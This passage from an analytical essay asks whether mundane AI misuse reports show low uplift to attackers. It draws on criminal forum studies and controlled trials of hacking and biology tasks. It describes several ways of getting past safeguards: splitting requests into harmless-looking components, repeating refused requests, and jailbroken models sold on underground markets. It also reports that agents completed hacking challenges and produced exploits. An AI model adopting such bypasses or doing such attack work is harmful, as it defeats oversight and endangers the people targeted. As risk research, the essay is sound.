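The inference to low uplift depends on the last assumption in the table, that the data are "missing at random". This means that whether a case is missing has nothing to do with its outcome. The assumption gives a single estimate, 1.1%, which is close to the truth in world A and far from it in world B. The detected cases cannot refute the assumption, because only the unseen cases could contradict it. In the 2026 paper, Manski says it is rarely credible for data that researchers collect by passive observation. It is credible in an ideal randomized experiment, where chance decides who gets the treatment.

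And the example is kinder than reality, because it lets investigators know what each person could have done without AI.

### Why more reports of the same kind don't help

The long run of mundane cases does not establish that AI uplift is low, even though OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all reached similar conclusions.

Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. If some outcomes are missing, a larger sample adds more missing outcomes along with the observed ones. If the example were ten times larger, the company would detect 1,810 misusers, find 20 serious cases among them and miss 8,190 people, and the possible share of serious cases would still range from 0.2% to 82%.

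More reports would help in the two-worlds example only because the example fixes all the other numbers. With 100 times as many people, the company would expect 185 serious cases in world A and 240 in world B, and it could easily tell those apart. But if about 1.3% of unskilled misusers in world A had serious results, instead of 1%, the company would expect the same number of detected cases in both worlds, although the true totals would be about 17 per thousand misusers in world A and 69 in world B. No number of reports could then separate the worlds by the count alone.

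More reports would help if they recorded each person's skill and if the skilled people in them were typical of skilled people in general. A company that had detected 100 skilled misusers could then check whether about five or about 60 of them had got serious results. But published reports seldom establish how skilled a person was, and the skilled attackers who get noticed may be the careless ones.

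Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 conference paper in which Baram, Vićić and Gartzke warned that collecting more data for databases of cyber incidents only looks like a solution, because nonpublic cases may differ from public ones. Trends in these counts can also mislead. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two opposite distortions in a public database of AI incidents: people report more when AI is in the news, and individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. A rise or fall in reports could therefore come from these distortions rather than from a change in the number of incidents.

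Publishers' choice of cases can also make attackers look more capable than they are. *A tale of two cybers*, a study of commercial security firms' threat reports, argues that the firms favor high-end threats to high-profile victims and neglect attacks on civil society groups. If AI companies likewise publish their most striking cases, the rest of what they detect is probably even more mundane. This supports the case for low uplift among the people they catch, but it isn't evidence about the people they miss.

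### "No novel capability" is a poor measure of uplift

The third premise, that mundane use means little uplift, is doubtful even for the attackers the companies caught. AI that gave an attacker "no novel capability" could still have made the attacker much faster, and OpenAI itself wrote in October 2025 that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

Speed can decide whether an attack works. Suppose attackers need ten days to turn a newly announced software flaw into a working attack, and most organizations install the fix within seven. If AI cuts the ten days to three, the attackers can reach many of those organizations before they install the fix, even though AI hasn't taught the attackers to do anything new.

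Cost can create a similar threshold. Suppose a gang has to spend $1,000 on labor to research and deceive each victim, and takes $800 on average. It would lose money, so it doesn't attempt the fraud. If AI cuts the labor cost to $400, the same fraud earns $400 per victim, and the gang will repeat it as often as it can. An investigator who asked only whether the gang could do anything new would answer no, and would miss the increase from no frauds to thousands.

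Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2023 analysis by Musser of how much propagandists could save by using a language model. The savings depended on how much of the output was usable and how likely discovery was, not on novelty. Goldstein and Sastry also argue that attackers are unlikely to choose a tool that is no better than the alternatives. If so, the groups that kept using chatbots presumably thought the chatbots helped, although people also stick with tools out of habit or fashion.

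Testing for novelty can also make AI look more useful than it is. The AI-generated news presenters in Dragonbridge's propaganda were new, but they did not attract significantly more real viewers.

Although the test can't show whether uplift was low, there are decent reasons to use it. Investigators can check a chat log against public sources, but they have no baseline for measuring the time saved. For the very worst harms, the most urgent question may be whether someone can now do something that was previously out of reach.

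### Hidden experts are not evidence either

None of this shows that uplift was high. The two detected cases are as compatible with a share of 0.2% as with a share of 82%, and the example only assumes that the 100 skilled misusers exist.

The idea of hidden experts is also too easy to defend. Someone who believes that skilled attackers are getting spectacular results from AI can attribute a year with few serious cases to the attackers' skill at hiding, and treat a year with many as a sign that even more went undetected. But a finding supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and in that case the opposite finding must count against it. If believers would count either kind of year as confirmation, neither supports their view, and if no finding could count against it, it is useless as an account of what the models did.

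Goldstein and Sastry accept that claims about covert activity will always be hard to falsify, but the weak-actor explanation still makes predictions. In experiments, skilled people should get more out of the same model than unskilled people do, at least on some tasks. When police seize a skilled group's computers, or a company gets better at detecting such groups, AI should turn out to have made a large difference in some of the work they uncover. If such cases keep emerging and AI made little difference in them, the explanation should lose support. Its defenders should also show that skill explains the mundane record better than other possible causes, such as the models' refusals.

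We can't conclude that models which mostly did mundane things for attackers could do little else just because that may seem the simplest explanation. Manski (2026) knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Manski also argues that decision-makers need not pick one hypothesis and reject the rest. They can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall compared with the best choice in hindsight.

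### When would the inference be sound?

Mundane cases would be good evidence of low uplift if skilled attackers had a substantial chance of being detected and someone had measured that chance, for instance with test accounts that imitate them. With the 20% detection rate in the example, two serious cases were enough to nearly rule out world B. The inference would also work if independent evidence showed that AI helps skilled and unskilled people about equally, because the people the companies caught could then represent the rest. It would also work if serious results were so conspicuous that they would surface, and reveal the AI's role, without the AI company's help. In each case, investigators would still have to measure uplift in speed, scale and cost as well as novelty.

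Microsoft and Google came closest to meeting the first condition when they started from groups they already knew. For those groups, on those services, the lack of serious use is stronger evidence than it is in the top row of the detection table. How much stronger depends on how often the groups' most skilled members used accounts the companies could link to the groups, and neither company published an estimate.

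## What besides weak actors could keep detected misuse mundane?

Even a company that caught every attacker might find mostly mundane misuse, including from skilled attackers with a capable model. The model may have refused to do anything more serious. The attackers may not yet have learned to use it, or may already have had a cheaper method that worked. Or AI may have helped only with the early steps of a crime, when the hard part was getting paid.

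The weak-actor explanation predicts that skilled people get more out of the same model than unskilled people do. The other explanations make their own predictions, and several of these explanations may be true at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the weak-actor explanation does not |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | The same people get much more from an equally able model that doesn't refuse |
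| Slow adoption | Serious use grows over time, even if neither the models nor the attackers' hacking skills improve |
| Economics | Skilled attackers ignore AI that works if older tools are cheaper, and switch when its price falls |
| Late bottlenecks | AI speeds up the early steps for skilled attackers too, but they complete no more crimes |

### Refusals can look like inability

Suppose one model can solve 80% of the tasks that attackers bring to it but refuses 90% of their requests, while another refuses nothing but can solve only 8%. Attackers get working answers to 8% of their requests from either model. The provider can tell the two apart from the refusals in its logs, but someone reading a report about what attackers achieved can't.

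The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, could not finish running a benchmark of hacking tasks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, although SaferAI put it a few months behind Claude in ability. Scoring refusals as failures would have wrongly ranked GLM-5.2 as the more capable model.

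Refusals are also easy to confuse with the effects of skill. The Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report got around them by asking for components that looked harmless. If refusals stop beginners but only slow experts down, experts will get more out of the model, which is also what we would expect if weak actors were the explanation. Yet beginners might gain as much as experts from the same model without its safeguards. Comparing skilled and unskilled users of a restricted model therefore can't show whether experts gain more because they use the model's help better or because refusals hinder them less.

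An estimate of a model's uplift should take refusals into account if the question is how much harm the product does as sold, but not if it is what happens once people can download something equally capable and remove its safeguards.

That point now comes fairly soon after a leading model's release. Open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, out of the developer's sight. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven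 months.

If refusals had been the main thing holding attackers back, we would expect them to move to open models. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models take a lot of expertise and computing power. This is one analyst's impression, but it suggests that refusals were not blocking most of what those hackers wanted, or that the hackers had found ways around them. Axios also reported that underground markets sell jailbroken versions of leading models.

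### What did criminals say on their own forums?

Posts on criminal forums can come from people whom no AI company has caught, as well as people who tried AI and gave up. For *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, the security firm Sophos revisited some of these forums a year after its first study in November 2023. On one prominent Russian-language forum, it found fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. A handful of criminals had begun to use AI for spam and for researching targets. Attempts at malware were few and crude, and people who posted AI-written code risked ridicule. Sophos warned that the forums it selected might not represent criminals in general.

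*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is a far larger study. The researchers searched CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, for terms such as "GPT" and "vibe coding" (having a model write code from plain-language instructions). They found 808,526 threads and kept the 97,895 that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 10, 2025.

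After using software to sort these threads by topic, the researchers chose 3,203 to read. They drew 300 at random across dates and forums and another 300 across topics. A language model running on their own machines picked the remaining 2,603 because they seemed to discuss AI coding. About a fifth of these were irrelevant. The rest would have been misleading on their own because they made AI coding look like the main use, while the random draws included more common uses that the model's picks missed. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

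People on the forums were using AI to fill spam websites, run social media bots and deceive victims of romance scams. The researchers found little use of it for hacking itself. They saw no credible account of a model finding a new vulnerability or meaningfully improving malware, and almost no discussion of using agents to manage servers or cash out. Forum members were excited about "dark AI", chatbots sold for crime, but seldom described doing anything useful with it. People who said they had developed one widely reported product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

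The main finding is that chatbots' usefulness to forum members depended on skill. Members who could already program used chatbots much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets, to fix errors and write routine code, and some said this saved them a lot of time. Members warned that someone without the basics wouldn't know which part of the code had broken or how to ask for a fix. Beginners got more out of ready-made scripts, which others on the forums sell or give away, than out of chatbots.

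Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to July 10, 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read a further sample of 575. AI coding was widespread on the forums in 2026, but they still found that only people with existing skills used it effectively.

### Does this support the weak-actor explanation?

In part it does, because skilled people on these forums apparently did gain more from AI than beginners. But Hughes and colleagues also concluded that AI had caused little disruption overall, which is compatible with the result on skill. The skilled members mostly saved time looking things up, and they lost some of that time again checking the model's code. If beginners gain nothing and skilled people like these gain only modestly, then catching more of the skilled ones would have added few serious cases to the companies' reports.

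The researchers also have a good argument that they would have noticed something bigger. Criminals with a working method tend to sell it or write guides to it, and anyone who could show real results with AI would win customers and prestige. People did share methods and report results for spam and bots, where AI changed the business, which suggests that people on these forums talk when a tool works. The same search of these forums found nothing comparable for hacking.

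This is less convincing for people with more to lose. A spammer who shares a method risks competition, while a ransomware crew also risks arrest, and the researchers accept that the most effective users may have reasons not to post. People can also stop posting after they succeed. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people had learned how to produce them and no longer needed to ask. But those people had discussed the method before they went quiet. A hacking method that spread through the forums would probably have left similar discussion behind, but one that stayed within a closed group would not.

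The result on skill is also open to some doubt. Much of it comes from what experienced members said about AI, and their culture prizes technical mastery. Hughes and colleagues themselves interpret the claim that only real programmers can use AI well as partly an attempt to protect that value. People are also poor judges of how much a tool helps them. The researchers cite an early-2025 study in which software developers expected AI to make them more productive but took 19% longer on their tasks when they used it. The forum study didn't compare how anyone did the same job with and without a model, so it can't measure anyone's uplift.

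The researchers also left out state hackers and serious organized crime, the attackers who matter most to the dispute, and open forums don't show what happens in invitation-only groups. The researchers compared beginners with moderately skilled criminals, and a state team might gain much more from AI than either group, or less.

The main sample also ends before the agents of 2026. The follow-up covers the first half of that year, but it is much smaller, and a language model selected most of its threads. That method had given a skewed picture the first time.

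In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, researchers told industry "don't panic yet" because AI was not giving cybercriminals "real benefits in their own work". That fairly summarizes what beginners got from AI for hacking, but it understates the benefit to programmers who saved time and to people running bots. The researchers were more worried about companies adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill.

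### Why use AI if the old tools work?

The popularity of ready-made scripts suggests another reason beginners gained so little. Someone who can download a working script already has a good alternative to AI, so even an excellent model might add almost nothing, whatever the person's skill.

We could distinguish the two accounts if the scripts disappeared, for example because police closed the places that distribute them. Beginners should then turn to AI and do nearly as well as before if cheap scripts were the reason, but they should be stuck if the reason was lack of skill.

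Ready-made tools can also hide AI's contribution. The British ransomware seller apparently relied on Claude to write the product, but to a customer it would have looked like any other package for sale. Researchers reading that customer's posts would have classed the customer as a beginner who preferred a ready-made tool to AI, even though the customer was benefiting from AI indirectly.

Hughes and colleagues argue that coding skill did not limit most cybercrime businesses. The code was mostly old and pre-made, and success depended more on administration, customers and cashing out. On this view, a skilled criminal may have little reason to put effort into AI coding, even if it works well.

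Competition can also cancel out the gains from AI. People who earn ad revenue from spam websites told each other that their revenues were falling, partly because users were asking chatbots instead of searching and partly because Google had put AI summaries above its results. They responded by using AI to produce more pages. A spammer who does this may earn no more than in 2022, and an observer comparing the two incomes would see no effect from AI. But without AI, that spammer might now earn much less. AI still gives each spammer uplift, even if spammers as a group are no better off.

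Prices have fallen sharply since the first misuse reports. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. In another 2026 experiment, Epoch AI gave an open model, GLM 5.3, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to the browser's users. The model produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. That may be a bargain for a team that needs a way into a particular target's browser, but someone who buys stolen passwords and tries them on other sites has no use for such an exploit.

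In July 2026, researchers told Axios that high costs and little incentive to change tactics had been barriers to criminal use of AI, and that both barriers were beginning to fall. If economics was the main limit on AI use, skilled attackers should now be using AI more without having become more skilled. But an increase alone would not confirm this, because the models also improved as they got cheaper.

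### Were attackers just slow to adopt it?

Many of the criminals Sophos observed were waiting to see how the technology developed. This is common with new tools, which people have to fit into their existing work before they get much out of them. Criminals also have no investors to pay for failed experiments.

Some were also afraid of leaving a trail. One forum member told the others they had talked to GPT-4 every day for almost two years out of loneliness, then agreed that confiding in a company's chatbot was terrible security. Such worries probably delay disciplined attackers more than careless ones. If so, early misuse reports would include few skilled attackers even if companies were equally good at catching everyone, because many skilled attackers had not started using AI yet.

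Adoption has grown. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched nine hacking and fraud communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum, for 32 terms related to AI. The search covered 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026. AI came up about 1.4 times a month before ChatGPT's release and about 29 times a month afterwards. It was still a minor topic, with 1,102 mentions in all, or 0.3% of posts and comments. In the hacking community, though, threads about AI drew about as many comments as other threads, which suggests that members had come to treat AI as ordinary.

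Slow adoption looks less likely as the main reason beginners gained little, since Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding was in wide use by 2026 and beginners still struggled with it. It remains a plausible explanation for skilled groups outside the forums. Researchers can check this with an open-weight model, because a downloaded copy never changes. If criminals achieve more with the same copy a year later, the improvement must come from what they have learned or built around it.

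### Bottlenecks at the end of the crime

Suppose a gang can break into ten companies a month but only has enough people to negotiate ransoms and launder the money from three. If AI doubles the break-ins to twenty, the gang still collects three ransoms. The uplift is 2 on break-ins but 1, meaning no change, on income. A highly skilled team of hackers would have the same problem, so we could infer little about the skill of the hackers or the model from the missing crimes.

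The Dread data offer some support for this. Sundriyal and colleagues assigned the nine communities to six stages of fraud, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds.

| Stage | Mentions of AI | Share of the stage's posts and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and infrastructure | 682 | 1.04% |
| Obtaining stolen data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identities | 30 | 0.18% |
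| Defrauding banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering and cashing out | 5 | 0.04% |

The last two communities are small, but at the overall rate for all nine, they would still have had about 52 mentions of AI instead of eight. The stages also involve mostly different people, since 71.6% of users posted in only one. So a hacker who works faster with AI may still have to wait for a money launderer who doesn't use it.

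These are only mentions, though, and nobody checked whether AI was useful at each stage. Launderers may have fewer occasions than programmers to name a chatbot, and more reason to hide their methods.

A ransomware attack in 2026 shows how AI can speed up a break-in without getting the attacker paid. According to the security company Sysdig, a single hacker used AI agents to automate most of the attack, and at one point an agent rewrote failing exploit code in 31 seconds. But Walton told Axios that the model may have invented the bitcoin address in the ransom demand, and that the attacker had not encrypted the victim's data in a recoverable way. If that is right, a ransom payment would not have reached the attacker or restored the data. A more competent criminal might have caught both mistakes, so the case also fits the weak-actor explanation.

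Sometimes the bottleneck is the model. AISI also tested models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although it had matched that model on short, separate hacking tasks. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking ability for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. The simulation had no defenders, so a well-guarded network would be harder. This kind of late bottleneck is a form of the weak-AI explanation that applies only to long attacks.

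Anthropic found that the 832 banned accounts in its study had collectively used AI for all 14 categories of attack activity in the standard catalog, from reconnaissance to damage. So attackers try AI even in the late stages of a break-in. But the catalog ends with the damage to the victim, so it doesn't cover the laundering that follows. To find out whether AI has removed a bottleneck, investigators would have to follow the same groups until they got paid, which AI companies can rarely do from their own logs.

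## What do controlled trials show at different skill levels?

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers give participants the same task and let chance decide who gets the AI. They can then compare similar people with and without it, which they can't do for a real attack because nobody can rerun it without the AI. The two groups should be about equally skilled, so skill can't explain a difference in their results, as it can when attackers choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. The data also include people who fail and people who would be hard to catch in a real attack.

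To test whether uplift depends on skill, researchers can group participants by skill and compare each group's average results with and without AI. The weak-actor explanation predicts larger gains for more skilled groups, at least on some tasks. Even a good trial leaves some doubt about why the gains differ, because researchers can randomly assign access to AI but not skill. If programmers gain more than novices, it may be because they have had more practice with chatbots.

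### RAND's hacking trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a trial of this kind on hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. It tested 157 people, who were either novices or technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The trial did not include expert hackers. Participants attempted capture-the-flag challenges, in which people break into deliberately vulnerable systems. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, and formed three chains, each a complete attack. Half the participants could use leading AI models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

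For the most part, AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain, so chance could easily explain the differences RAND saw. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

That is the opposite of what the weak-actor explanation predicts, but the 13-point gap between the tiers is very uncertain. Suppose the 157 people were split evenly into four groups (novice or technical, with or without AI) and half of each group finished the chain. The standard error of the gap, roughly how far chance typically shifts it, would be about 16 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from novices gaining 18 points less than technical participants to novices gaining 44 points more. A trial of this size could detect a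 very large effect of AI across all participants, but it can't show which tier gains more.

The harder chains are even less informative about skill, because nearly everyone failed them and there are no gains to compare. They do suggest that a 2025 chatbot was not enough to help a moderately technical person complete a difficult attack in the eight hours RAND allowed. For people at that level, this supports the weak-AI explanation.

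Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave them some of the basics, or the motivation to keep going, more than it helped them carry out every step. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller experiment named after the slang for unskilled attackers who use other people's tools, also found a partial gain. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average.

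Among the people in RAND's trial who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either. Access to AI was randomly assigned, but comparing only people who finished brings back the selection problem that randomization is meant to remove. If AI helps some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they lower the AI group's average speed, and the comparison understates how much AI helped.

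Refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on, and the same people might have gained more from an equally capable model that never refused.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that it solved each challenge in under an hour and that the whole set cost less than $20 in model usage fees. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only to get around processes that had hung.

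| | Original trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| AI available | Leading models of 2025, used as chatbots | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in an agent, as of April 2026 |
| Who carried out the attack | The participant | The agent |
| Human's role | Decide what to ask, judge the answers, do the work | Write simple prompts and restart stalled work |
| Comparison group without AI | Yes | No |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved all of them |

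The retest changed the models, the tooling and the human's role all at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from no longer relying on a person to carry out each step. An agent can run a command, read the error message and try again within seconds. A person using a chatbot has to try each suggestion on the target, work out what went wrong and describe it to the model, and can make a mistake at any point.

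RAND would need at least two more tests to separate the effect of better models from the effect of running them as agents. One would run the 2025 models in Claude Code, and the other would have novices question the 2026 models in a chat window. If the older models solved the challenges as agents, then the 2025 participants had failed to draw out abilities the models already had. If novices succeeded with the newer models as chatbots, better models would be enough to explain the change.

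AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* provides separate evidence that the models improved. It compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, all working as agents, on AISI's 32-step corporate network attack and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each generation of models did better than the last on the same computing budget. Raising that budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. This required no particular technical skill from the operator, so an unskilled attacker could make up for some of their missing expertise by paying for more tokens.

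RAND's results probably understate what people could have done with the best AI tools of the time, because the participants used chatbots. Claude Code was already available when the trial began, and the criminal who stole data from at least 17 organizations in 2025 had used it.

The retest's times and costs are harder to interpret because not every run was a fresh attempt. RAND saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target.

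The retest still matters a great deal for unskilled attackers, because almost no novices in the original trial could complete the harder challenges without AI. If novices can run the agent as RAND's researchers did, their uplift on these challenges is close to the maximum, and a skilled user couldn't gain any more. Mundane misuse in 2026 would then be hard to explain by a lack of hacking skill, at least against vulnerable, undefended systems. How much a skilled hacker could have gained from the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 remains unknown.

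### Novices in a biology laboratory

Much of the skill in biology is manual, which makes it harder for a model to take over the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials and a virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

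Chance gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain a small effect here. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, published these completion rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
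|---|---|---|
| Handling small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core task) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core task) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The main measure was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could only have detected a very large effect. By a rough calculation, AI would have had to triple the completion rate, from about 7% to about 20%, for the trial to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

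The partial results look better for AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have given novices a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely. Active Site reports that many experts had expected a larger benefit.

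The chat logs show some of what went wrong. The model gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but it often made mistakes when they needed it to analyze sequences and recommend particular materials for assembling DNA. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was about as likely to ask for the correct ones. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the model was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

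Hong and colleagues also found no sign that how much AI helped participants grow cells depended on their reasoning ability or their earlier experience with AI or biology. But 84% of the participants had scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so the study mostly compared novices with slightly more experienced novices.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Four of the five people with AI completed a procedure with bacteria within two attempts, compared with three of the five without it. The pilot was too small to add much, and experts helped anyone who got stuck.

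### When the model does better than the person using it

AI helped much more with biology problems that people could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-relevant questions and problems, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

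This trial was only partly randomized. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy switched between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern. Another 47, with backgrounds in science or engineering and some programming experience, mostly did one task each and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, the assisted novices also beat experts working without AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so that comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

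The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In principle, a novice could have matched the model by pasting in each question and submitting its answer. Those who scored lower may have asked poorer questions or rejected correct answers. Suppose a novice scores 10% alone and 40% with a model that would score 50% by itself. The novice's uplift is fourfold, but the model added only 30 of a possible 40 points, so a quarter of its potential contribution was lost.

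This is direct evidence for part of the weak-actor explanation because it shows that users can get much less from a model than it can provide. Judging the models by the novices' answers would have underrated them, and an investigator could make the same mistake by judging a model on what a banned account achieved with it. The models had safeguards, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, so most would not have blamed refusals for their results.

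An expert in the subject might not make up the shortfall, because the missing skill may be skill with AI, or just a sense of when to trust it. These tests also supply a precise question, whereas an attacker has to work out what to ask. In a laboratory, someone also has to carry out the steps by hand.

Anthropic found that trained biologists added little to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. For the model's April 2026 system card (the safety report released with it), Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or biodefense 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve biologists working with the model averaged 4.3 failures. In five further runs, the model working as an agent averaged 4.0.

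The biologists gained from the model, since they wrote significantly better protocols than six people who had only the internet. But their training did not visibly improve on what the agent did. With groups this small, a moderate improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Do experts gain more?

The weak-actor explanation is mainly about skilled attackers, and the largest trials left them out. RAND studied people below expert level, and Hong and colleagues recruited novices. The biologists in Anthropic's trial were highly trained, but not in the kind of work the test was meant to represent.

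There is a good case for testing experts first, because someone who knows a field can ask precise questions and recognize a wrong answer, and may be missing only one piece of knowledge. In Musheno's metaphor of the ladder and gate, a few extra rungs could get that person through. Experts might therefore become dangerous well before novices do, in which case a company that waited for novices to succeed in a trial would notice too late. Some past attackers had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science.

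One reason to test novices is that they far outnumber experts. If the wish to cause mass harm is equally rare in both groups, and there are a thousand times as many novices, then a thousand times as many novices have that wish. Another reason is that experts may gain little from a model because they already know most of the information it would provide. The arguments for testing novices and for testing experts can both be right, in which case experts become dangerous sooner but novices eventually account for more of the danger.

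The clearest trial with an expert group supports the view that experts gain little from AI. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers do this to find flaws, and defenders do it to analyze malware. In the trial, 24 novices and 24 experts each attempted two challenges, with AI assistance on one of them, chosen at random. With AI, the novices' comprehension rate rose by about 98% and matched the experts' rate. The experts' own performance hardly changed, and AI sometimes made it worse because the model reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist or gave other misleading results.

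A similar result for skilled attackers would be evidence against the weak-actor explanation, but the trial tested only a narrow use of AI. Participants could read the code but not run it, and the AI mostly explained and labeled code. An agent that tests its own ideas might help an expert more, or might leave the expert with little to contribute. The trial also relied on participants' ratings of their own expertise.

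For its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six PhD-level biologists, each with someone who specialized in using AI, and asked each pair to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage.

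That is weak evidence, because if the six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The exercise could also have missed a real advantage for specialists. It didn't measure uplift, since every team had AI. Graders estimated that the plans, which took the teams 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody tested that estimate with a team that had no AI.

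In Anthropic's chemistry tests of the same model, by contrast, users with more scientific expertise got more capability out of it, although non-experts also did significantly better with it than a group that had only the internet. Several expert testers of the earlier Mythos Preview had independently concluded that it helped users most in the areas they knew least about, though one warned that people may just be bad at noticing errors outside their own field.

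Anthropic has relied partly on judgment to assess uplift for experts. It thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It thinks Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons, but it is unsure how much the model would speed up people who already have the expertise.

People with mid-level skills may gain the most from AI. IT Brief New Zealand reported results from a contest run by Hack The Box, a company that provides hacking exercises. Low-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Mid-level teams had the largest advantage from AI, up to 3.89 times on medium-difficulty tasks. The contest did not assign AI at random, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways. But if the pattern is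 real, a trial that compared only novices with experts would miss the people who gain the most.

### Can programmers stand in for skilled attackers?

Experienced programmers are easier to recruit for trials than skilled criminals and do some of the same work. In the early-2025 experiment that Hughes and colleagues cited, AI made experienced developers 19% slower. When METR (2026), the research nonprofit that ran the experiment, tested later tools, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

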